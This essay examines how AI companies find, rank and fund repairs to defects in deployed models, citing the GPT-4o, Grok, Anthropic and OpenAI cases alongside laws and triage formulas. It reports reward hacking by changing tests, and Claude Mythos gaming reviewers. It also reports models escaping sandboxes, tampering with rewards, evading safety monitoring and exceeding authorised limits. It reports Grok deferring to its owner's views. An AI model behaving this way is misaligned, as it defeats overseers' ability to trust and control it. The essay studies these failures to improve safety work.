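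On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. The notice did not give sycophancy as a reason. OpenAI said Business, Enterprise and Edu customers would keep GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April. In June, OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to developers through its API.

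The retirement therefore ended most people's use of the model without fixing it. The API version may also have behaved differently from the one in ChatGPT, which Willison notes was a custom version of GPT-4o.

### Musk's attempt to correct Grok through its system prompt

A leader who doesn't want to wait for training can have someone edit the system prompt. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wanted its chatbot Grok to give less "woke" answers, and on 4 July 2025 he announced that it had improved significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI told Grok that weekend, in its published instructions, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk's aim was largely political, but the method would have been the same for a safety defect.

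Late on 7 July, Pacific time, xAI released an update that accidentally brought back some old instructions. For the next 16 hours, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then disabled the account's replies.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations on the prompt, which is far quicker than ablating training data. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, these instructions made Grok repeat the hatred in other people's posts. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt. The Decoder's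 *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI attributed the episode to the prompt and not to the underlying model.

Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. Several hours of rewriting Grok's instructions had not solved the problem, which he blamed on "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the general model a developer trains on huge amounts of text before adapting it to a product. Musk expected xAI's next foundation model, V7, to be much better.

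The two explanations are compatible. The outburst followed a change in the instructions, and xAI's ablations pointed to particular lines in them, so the prompt was probably the immediate cause. But an instruction to be engaging would not produce praise of Hitler in every model. Musk was describing how hard it was to find any wording that would push this model away from one set of views without pushing it into another.

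The New York Times tested the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had written at different times. By 11 July the new prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If the underlying model stayed the same throughout the test, the prompts changed Grok's answers substantially, but often not in the way Musk wanted.

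The Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which didn't include these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This weakens Musk's claim that the foundation model was the main obstacle, at least on political questions. It also shows how limited an order to change the prompt is, since xAI's edits didn't affect the version that businesses used.

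A new defect appeared in the same week, after xAI released Grok 4. When people asked the model for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering. When asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched for what Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said that Grok had identified xAI as its maker and inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner.

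xAI again responded by editing the prompt. In a comment there, it wrote that this was not the policy it wanted for a "truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). By 15 July it had added an instruction that Grok must base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also found a separate edit about Grok's surname. Having no surname, the model had searched the web for one and found jokes about MechaHitler.

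xAI thus treated the prompt as a stopgap and promised to repair the weights, but gave no date. Outsiders had little way to check whether it made the repair, because it had not yet published system cards describing how it trained and tested its models.

Editing a prompt is quick partly because few people have to agree to it. In May 2025 an xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions without authorisation, and Grok repeated the claim in public until the company stopped it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces several of xAI's edits from a single week. It warns that people may take behaviour produced by a prompt for a trait of the model. An executive who judges a repair by chatting with the product could make the same mistake.

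### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI make companies report certain incidents, correct certain systems or pay for harm. None of the laws in the table expressly requires a company to change a model's weights.

| Law | When it applies | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the Act |
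| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Since 2 August 2026 | Carry out measures that the European Commission requests for a general-purpose model |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by a defective product, including one that lacked a necessary safety update |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents |
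| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents |

Article 20 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to correct a defect. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and tell the distributors and the organisations that use it. The provider may choose among these remedies, so a company whose hiring software unfairly rejects women could retrain the model, put a check on its output or switch it off, provided the result complies with the Act. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and popularity alone does not make an ordinary chatbot one. The EU postponed the duties in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments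 that entered into force in July 2026.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask providers of the general-purpose models behind such chatbots to comply with their duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

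The EU AI Act is probably the law most likely to lead a developer to repair a model's weights, although Article 93 leaves the method open. Before making a formal request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider, which can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. A developer that offered to retrain its model by a certain date could be legally required to do so, but only because it had chosen that remedy.

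Each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law. The directive covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates that were needed to keep the product safe and were within its control.

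If the household assistant becomes unsafe after medical guidance changes, and the company knows this but issues no update, a user who ends up in hospital as a result could have a claim, even if the assistant's advice was sound when it went on sale. The directive does not itself require the company to issue updates, but failing to issue them can make it liable for the harm. A filter that reliably blocked the dangerous advice would protect the company from such claims as well as retraining would.

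California's SB 53 mainly requires reporting and transparency from developers of the most powerful models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for the report.

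SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As with Article 93, a company could make a repair a legal duty by promising it, but few companies have a reason to promise something so specific. The public description of OpenAI's incident plan, for example, sets no deadline for lasting solutions.

Most of these duties would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update, even if all of them had applied in April 2025. Flattery did not meet California's definition of a critical incident, and ChatGPT in general use was not a high-risk system under Article 20. The Commission could have acted under Article 93 only if it had evidence of a breach or a systemic risk. A user who suffered psychological harm could have sought compensation, but would have had to prove that the product was defective and had caused the harm.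 OpenAI withdrew the update within days anyway, after users complained.

### Naming the result and leaving the layer to engineers

It seems reasonable for a mandate to specify the result and let engineers choose where to make the fix, since they know the system better than a legislator or chief executive does. Retraining can damage other abilities, and a rule that always required it could delay a good filter by weeks. Requiring new weights would also be odd when the fault is in the prompt, as it apparently was in Grok's 16-hour outburst. Car regulation works similarly. NHTSA examines whether a recall removed the danger but doesn't tell engineers which lines of software to change.

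People who give such orders often describe the result they want too narrowly. X's January 2026 ban on undressing people in pictures applied to the @Grok account, and journalists used the Grok chatbot instead. An order that "users of our app must not receive dangerous advice" doesn't cover business customers who use the same weights through the API, and a filter in the app may satisfy it without changing the weights.

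A mandate can avoid this without mentioning weights if it specifies the conditions under which the result must hold. For example, it might require the household assistant to object in at least 999 of 1,000 new test conversations in which a user proposes an unsafe change of dose. The tests would be in English and Portuguese, with the classifier off and a business customer's system prompt in place of the company's own. The engineers may still try any fix, but without the classifier and the company's prompt, they will probably have to retrain the model.

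Such a demanding standard isn't always justified. If the company serves the model only through its own app and will never offer it elsewhere, a well-tested filter may protect users just as well. The conditions should match how people will use the model, including the developer's own staff. A rule that applied only to the finished product would not have covered the unfiltered tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A sensible order for those tests would allow hacking, since banning it would defeat their purpose, but would require the model to stay within its assigned targets even without a filter to stop it.

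A numerical target also gives the training team a reason to train on the test, which can hide a defect, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company can reduce this risk by having a separate group run the test and keep some of its conversations secret from the training team.

Someone must also have the authority to delay a release when the test result is missing. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and some testers sensed a problem, but the company had no test whose failure would have stopped the launch.

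## How safety fixes compete with capability work

A manager with the authority to delay a release may still leave a defect unfixed because the repair would take people and computers away from other projects. Most of those projects are capability work, which makes a model better at difficult tasks or adds features that customers will pay for.

### What a repair uses up

Skilled staff are often the scarcest resource. Tracing a bad answer to its cause requires engineers who know how the company trains its models, and those engineers could otherwise be making the next model better at programming. Many repairs also need specialists, such as the pharmacists who wrote test questions for the household assistant, and reviewers who decide whether an automated warning is correct.

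In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. The figures cover a single week and do not separate repairs of known defects from other safety research, so they cannot show whether a shortage of computing power delayed any particular repair.

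A retrained model also needs a place in the release schedule. Suppose the company behind the household assistant releases new weights every six weeks and stops accepting changes two weeks before each release. A team that misses the cut-off by a day waits another six weeks. System-level fixes don't have to wait for the next release, which is one reason they tend to come first.

### Ranking defects by harm and effort

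A developer with more known defects than engineers has to do triage, which means ranking the defects to decide which one to fix first. A simple method starts with an estimate of the harm that each defect does:

expected harm per week = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of conversations a week in which the defect could appear. The failure rate is the share of those conversations that go wrong, and severity is the average harm from one failure, in whatever units the company chooses. Dividing by the effort gives the priority:

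priority = expected harm per week / engineer-weeks needed for the fix

In this invented example, the household assistant has two defects and the company has one engineer to repair them.

| | Defect A: gives unsafe advice about doses | Defect B: sends reminders to the wrong relative |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a week | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severity of one failure | 10 units | 1 unit |
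| Expected harm per week | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Effort | 20 engineer-weeks | 1 engineer-week |
| Priority | 50 | **100** |

The engineer should fix defect B first, even though defect A does ten times as much harm each week. Fixing B first leaves A in place for one extra week, which adds 1,000 units of harm, while fixing A first leaves B in place for 20 extra weeks, which adds 2,000.

This is Smith's rule, named after Wayne E. Smith, who published it in 1956 for scheduling jobs on a single machine. The proof compares two neighbouring jobs. Let h₁ and h₂ be the harm per week from two defects, and p₁ and p₂ the weeks needed to fix them. Starting with the first defect makes the second wait p₁ weeks, which costs h₂p₁. Starting with the second costs h₁p₂. The first should therefore come first when

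h₂p₁ < h₁p₂, which is the same as h₁/p₁ > h₂/p₂

If a longer list is not in order of priority, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the total harm. Repeating these swaps puts the whole list in order of priority, so that order gives the lowest total harm.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates. If one failure of A does more than 20 units of harm instead of 10, A's priority rises above 100 and the order reverses. Few companies could say with confidence whether a piece of bad medical advice is 10 or 20 times as harmful as a misdirected reminder. Faster repairs would also change the order, and automated repair of the kind Chen and colleagues tested could greatly shorten A's 20 weeks.

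A quick containment measure can lower the priority of the lasting repair. Suppose a filter that takes one engineer-week would prevent 80% of the harm from A. Its priority is 800, so the engineer builds it first. Defect A now causes 200 units of harm a week, but retraining the model still takes 20 engineer-weeks, so the priority of retraining falls from 50 to 10. If a new defect like B turns up every week, the engineer will never begin the retraining.

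The formula supports that decision as long as the filter covers all users. If business customers use the same model without the filter, the company has to count their conversations when it calculates exposure. A triage team that looks only at complaints from the company's own app will give retraining too low a priority.

Smith's rule also assumes that one team does one job at a time and that each defect does the same harm every week. A company with a fast-growing user base should give more weight to defects that reach new users. Engineers who can fix several defects in one training run should treat them as a single job with their combined harm and effort.

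### Rare, severe harms and release gates

Expected harm is a poor guide when the worst outcome is very severe and its probability is little more than a guess. Suppose the household assistant has a third defect, C, that could make it order the wrong medicine for thousands of patients at once. The company estimates that this would cause a million units of harm and that the repair would take ten engineer-weeks.

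| Chance of the accident in a given week | Expected harm per week | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

C could rank last or tie with B for first, and experience won't settle which soon, because even at the highest of these rates the company would have about a 95% chance of going a year without an accident. At the middle rate, C and B have the same expected harm per week, but most people would care that the company can apologise for a misdirected reminder and cannot undo a mass poisoning.

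Developers therefore handle some dangers with a release gate, a condition that a model must meet before the company releases it or continues its training. The company might decide not to release a new version until the assistant has placed 3,000 simulated orders without a serious mistake. It no longer has to guess the weekly probability, although someone must still choose the number 3,000. The gate also gives the product team a reason to lend its engineers to the repair.

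A release gate holds back everything else in the same version, including repairs to other defects, so a company that put a gate on every complaint would release almost nothing.

Some gates also depend on judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A gate tied to such a threshold can stay open only because the people in charge interpret the evidence differently.

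### Comparing a repair with a new feature

The priority formula can rank repairs because they all reduce harm. A new feature brings in revenue and gives users something they want, and the formula includes neither. To compare a repair with a feature, the company first has to decide how much it would pay to prevent one unit of harm.

Suppose a new voice for the household assistant would take 20 engineer-weeks and earn $200,000 a week, or $10,000 for each engineer-week. Fixing B prevents 100 units of weekly harm per engineer-week, and fixing A prevents 50. If the company values preventing a unit of harm at more than $200, both fixes come before the voice. At values between $100 and $200, only fix B comes before the voice. Below $100, the voice comes before both fixes.

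The answer also depends on whose costs the company counts. If a unit of harm costs users $300 but costs the company only $50 in refunds and lost customers, the company makes more money by building the voice, but its users would be better off with both repairs. Laws such as the EU's Product Liability Directive narrow this gap by making the manufacturer pay for some of the harm.

Some projects are both safety and capability work. A model that understands medicine better may attract customers and also give fewer dangerous answers. Anthropic's decision to count such work as capability is cautious, but another company could count it as safety and report a larger safety share without changing what its staff do.

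Many organisations avoid these calculations by reserving a fixed share of staff or computing power for safety, so repairs don't have to compete with new features every week. They still have to choose the size of the share and stick to it later.

### The "sell first, fix later" model

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the economics of the same temptation in ordinary software. A patch costs roughly the same to write whether a thousand people install it or a million, so a company has an incentive to release a buggy product early and invest in fixing it later, when it has more customers.

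Suppose a patch costs a company $2 million, however many customers use it, and is worth $5 to each customer. With 100,000 customers, the patch is worth $500,000 in total, and the company would lose money on it. With a million customers, it is worth $5 million. A carmaker replacing a part has to pay for each car, and in the model, market size does not affect the quality of such physical goods.

In the paper's model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because customers would benefit from having the product sooner. Arora and colleagues added a competitor in a 2003 working paper with the same title. In that version, the company whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and invested more in patching.

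Most leading AI models run on the developer's servers, which makes them more like hosted software. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extended the earlier research to this case. In its model, a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier, with more defects, and later fixes a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The hosting vendor earns more, even though it bears more of the cost of defects.

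These theories fit AI in one important respect. After retraining a model, a developer can move every user to the new weights at little extra cost per person, so repairing a popular model is good value.

Selling an AI system first and fixing it later works less well when the repair is uncertain, as retraining often is. The company may find that it cannot fix the defect. If it has released the model's weights openly, it also cannot make people install a fix.

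The case for early release also assumes that the people who suffer from the bugs also benefit from the product. Customers who know that a program crashes can pay less for it or wait for the patch. The women whose pictures Grok altered had not bought anything from xAI, and a later patch could not take back the images.

Rivals and other companies may affect how quickly a vendor repairs a known flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that a vendor's patching time depended on the other vendors with the same flaw, including those in entirely different markets. AI developers are in a similar position with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Once one company announces a fix, its competitors' customers can ask why they don't have one yet.

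### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

Anthropic has described what happened when its capability work outpaced the staff who checked it. The company was looking for faulty training, which can cause safety defects, before it released the models. Its response was mostly prevention rather than repair of a known defect in a deployed model, but the same kind of reviewer shortage also delays repairs.

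The faults were in reinforcement learning environments. A faulty environment might task a model with repairing a program but check only whether a test reports success, so the model can earn the reward by changing the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that allow cheating, or that a model can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

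The company had been building tools to catch such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's reward hacking only late in training. It started with a few classifiers and eventually ran automated checks on every environment before and during training. In February 2026 these efforts led it to discard three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers returned to a checkpoint from before this behavior appeared and changed the environments.

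By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. Staff also discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Configuration errors in code that had grown untidy over time caused the mistake.

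Working a little harder would not have been enough. If, to use invented numbers, teams submit 120 environments a week and reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. Stopping new submissions lets the reviewers clear it in two weeks, but the backlog starts growing again when submissions resume unless the company has also made reviews faster or the environments better.

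In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and added protections against training on the chain of thought. Meanwhile, the teams that had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors, and kept them out of training until their owners had fixed them. It also rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass it before returning to training.

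Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic does not explain why. A large backlog may have contributed, since dismissing a warning is the quickest way to clear it. Many earlier false alarms could also have contributed. The company has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic tested how much harm such environments can do by training a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted computing environment and attacked other systems. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

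The experiment is good evidence that training on a high proportion of faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the much smaller proportion in normal training. Anthropic suspects that its quality checks prevented worse incidents and that the remaining gaps in those checks contributed to the ones that occurred. Its later investigation of Claude Mythos 5, described above, found no single root cause.

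### Moving 150 engineers to security

In the same month, Anthropic's security team began a separate company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company had concluded that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its protection against them, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The effort took precedence over other work, including research.

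Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old systems.

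Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their earlier projects. Without such criteria, a manager with an upcoming launch could pull engineers back one at a time until nobody was left on the security work. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

Anthropic acknowledges that its effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' computing environments. The next failure, the break-ins it disclosed in July, happened during such evaluations. Afterwards, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. It had restarted most of this training by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still awaited human review.

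Safety projects also compete with each other. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic moved the deadline for designing an extremely secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September 2026. It wanted its staff to speed up a broad set of ordinary security improvements first. It expected the change to make its systems safer overall, which is the reasoning behind the triage formula. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the postponed goal.

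Anthropic publishes these goals partly as a "forcing function" to make departments that don't share a manager coordinate their work. This deadline still slipped, but because it was public, the company had to explain why.

### OpenAI's pauses and its computing pledge

OpenAI stopped some of its capability work in 2026. It paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

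A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only when it was confident that further safeguards were in place.

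Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model, which is how a release gate should work. But shelving a model does not repair it, and the staff and chips that a pause frees may not go towards a repair.

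OpenAI's earlier attempt to reserve computing power for safety went badly. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

That promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total, and OpenAI would be spreading it over four years. The announcement also gave no yearly amounts, so nobody could tell after the first year whether OpenAI was behind.

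Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The episode shows how easily a general promise of resources can fail when the recipients have to keep asking for them. Most of Superalignment's work was research on future systems, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI denied resources to repairs of its existing models.

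### Anthropic's change to its pausing commitment

A company can also promise to pause development if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards a model needs to the model's abilities, but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

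Nathan Calvin criticized the change, including it in a list of Anthropic's decisions that he considered hard to reconcile with its stated concern about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave his own list, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and supporting California's SB 53. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that it gave up a good deal by making these decisions.

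Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic gave up revenue and speed for safety several times, and the April freeze is another example. But its managers made each of those decisions at the time and could have decided otherwise. The old policy would have committed them in advance to stopping, even when stopping might be most expensive. When a known defect is serious enough to justify a pause, the new policy leaves more to the judgement of people who also have to think about competitors.

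### Whether competition forces delay

Some people argue that a developer has little choice but to release a model with a known defect, because a rival will overtake it while it makes repairs. Suppose two companies find the same defect, and each can either spend two months repairing it or release its new model at once. These invented scores combine each company's profit and reputation.

| | Rival repairs first | Rival releases at once |
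|---|---|---|
| Company repairs first | 8 for the company, 8 for the rival | 3 for the company, 10 for the rival |
| Company releases at once | 10 for the company, 3 for the rival | 5 for the company, 5 for the rival |

The company scores higher by releasing at once, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both score 5 when they could have scored 8. Under these assumptions, a company that only cares more about safety falls behind, and an enforceable agreement would leave both better off. The remark "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin's list attributes to Anthropic, expresses the same worry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company would expect its figures, including how it divides computing power, to shift if developers coordinated their pace.

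The events of 2026 suggest that real companies have more freedom than the table implies. Anthropic moved 150 engineers and OpenAI suspended training without any such agreement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was still improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company accelerating this quickly could probably have sustained a longer freeze.

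The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic thought it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what outsiders can learn about the trade-off, as well as what companies do about it.

Others argue that most safety work also improves the product. A model that cheats on programming tests is bad at programming, and users will soon abandon one that deletes their databases. Broken training environments waste computing power as well as reinforcing bad behavior, so Anthropic's freeze may have helped its capability work too.

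This argument holds best when users notice the defect and suffer from it themselves. It fails when they enjoy the defect, as many did with GPT-4o's flattery, or when someone else bears the harm, as with Grok's images. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release the less cautious version of Claude Mythos 5, which its employees found more usable. Developers cannot rely on customers to make fixing such defects profitable, so they need a release gate, a reserved budget or a law.

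Two proposals would give outsiders a say in how developers divide resources between safety and capability work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests setting thresholds for the risks of automated AI research. Crossing one would trigger incentives to move computing power and talent towards safety work or towards putting existing AI to wider use. Unlike a release gate, which only holds back a model, this would redirect resources.

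In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish the share that goes to capability research. In their illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They concede that a company could cheat their basic method, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect such a large fall, but of little use for checking a safety budget as small as the one Anthropic reported.

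## How a review tells undetected, preventable and unresourced failures apart

When a defect harms someone, the developer has to explain why the defect was still there. Managers may answer that nobody knew about it, that nothing could have stopped it, or that they had no staff to fix it. The remedy depends on which answer is true. The company needs better monitoring if it missed the defect, or a change in how it sets priorities if it knew and did nothing.

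A careful reviewer asks three separate questions: whether anyone detected the defect, whether an available measure could have prevented the harm, and whether the fix went without resources. The answer to all three can be yes, so the reviewer does not stop after finding one explanation.

### The evidence for each answer

| Question | What the reviewer has to establish | Evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
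| Detected? | Whether a signal existed, who saw it, whether they understood it, and whether it reached someone able to act | Alerts, complaints, test results, tickets, messages, interviews | Hindsight bias, which makes a faint warning look obvious once the outcome is known |
| Preventable? | Whether a measure that was known and available at the time would have stopped the harm | Design documents, dated test results, other companies' practices, reruns of the incident with the measure in place | Judging people by a fix that nobody had yet developed |
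| Unresourced? | Whether someone requested and costed a fix, who refused or postponed it, and what received the resources instead | Requests, estimates, staffing and computing records, budgets, minutes, interviews | Accepting "we lacked resources" without asking who allocated them |

A reviewer can check for hindsight bias by mixing the crucial ticket with 50 others from the same week and asking engineers who don't know what happened to rank them by severity. If the engineers put it near the bottom, the person who first read it was probably not careless. The ticket may have lacked the detail needed to make the danger clear.

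Preventability also depends on timing. A repair that takes six weeks could not have stopped an injury three weeks after the first report, although switching off the feature might have. Few measures work every time, so reviewers can often conclude only that a measure would probably have prevented the injury.

The resource question is the easiest to get wrong, because every company has fewer engineers than it would like. The reviewer has to find out what the engineers were working on instead of fixing the defect. A lack of requests for more staff doesn't prove that the team had enough, since people may stop asking after repeated refusals. The reviewer won't find this in triage records but might learn it from interviews.

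### An invented case with one record missing

Suppose the household assistant sometimes keeps reminding people to take a medicine after their doctor has stopped it. A woman goes to hospital with internal bleeding because she kept taking a blood thinner for nine days after she should have stopped. The reviewer finds these records.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| 14 March | A pharmacist complains about the fault. A support worker files the complaint under "reminder settings", with low priority. |
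| 2 April | A tester reproduces the fault in 60 of 2,000 conversations and warns the head of product that it could cause an overdose. |
| 9 April | An engineer tests a prototype that asks users to confirm their list of medicines. The fault appears in 3 of 2,000 conversations. The engineer estimates that one person could finish the fix in three weeks. |
| 16 April | The minutes of a planning meeting record that the head of product postponed the fix until July and assigned the only two free engineers to a new voice. |
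| 25 May | The woman tells the assistant that her doctor has stopped the blood thinner. The reminders continue. |
| 3 June | She goes to hospital. |

The defect was detected. The support worker misunderstood the complaint, but the tester understood the danger and, more than seven weeks before the woman's conversation, told someone who could act on it.

The failure was **probably preventable**. If an engineer had started on 16 April, the fix would have been ready by 7 May. The prototype reduced failures by 95%, so it would most likely have worked for the user too. The reviewer can check by running her conversation through the prototype many times.

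**Unresourced: yes.** Someone had requested and costed the fix, and two engineers were free. The head of product gave both to the voice.

Suppose instead that nobody kept the minutes. The head of product remembers having no engineers to spare, and the engineer remembers getting no reply. The first two answers stay the same, but the third becomes "not established", because the head of product may have refused the fix, forgotten it or never put it on the agenda.

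It would be careless for a reviewer to write "insufficient resources" and recommend hiring, because the head of product could assign the new engineers to the voice as well. Staffing records could show that two engineers started on the voice on 17 April, but not whether anyone had weighed that work against the fix.

### Columbia and the question of who moved the money

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the heat protection on the left wing, according to Spaceflight Now.

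The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined NASA's budget, history and management as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. It did so because, according to its *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), many inquiries find a technical fault and link it to one person's mistake, and once both are corrected, people wrongly believe the problem is solved.

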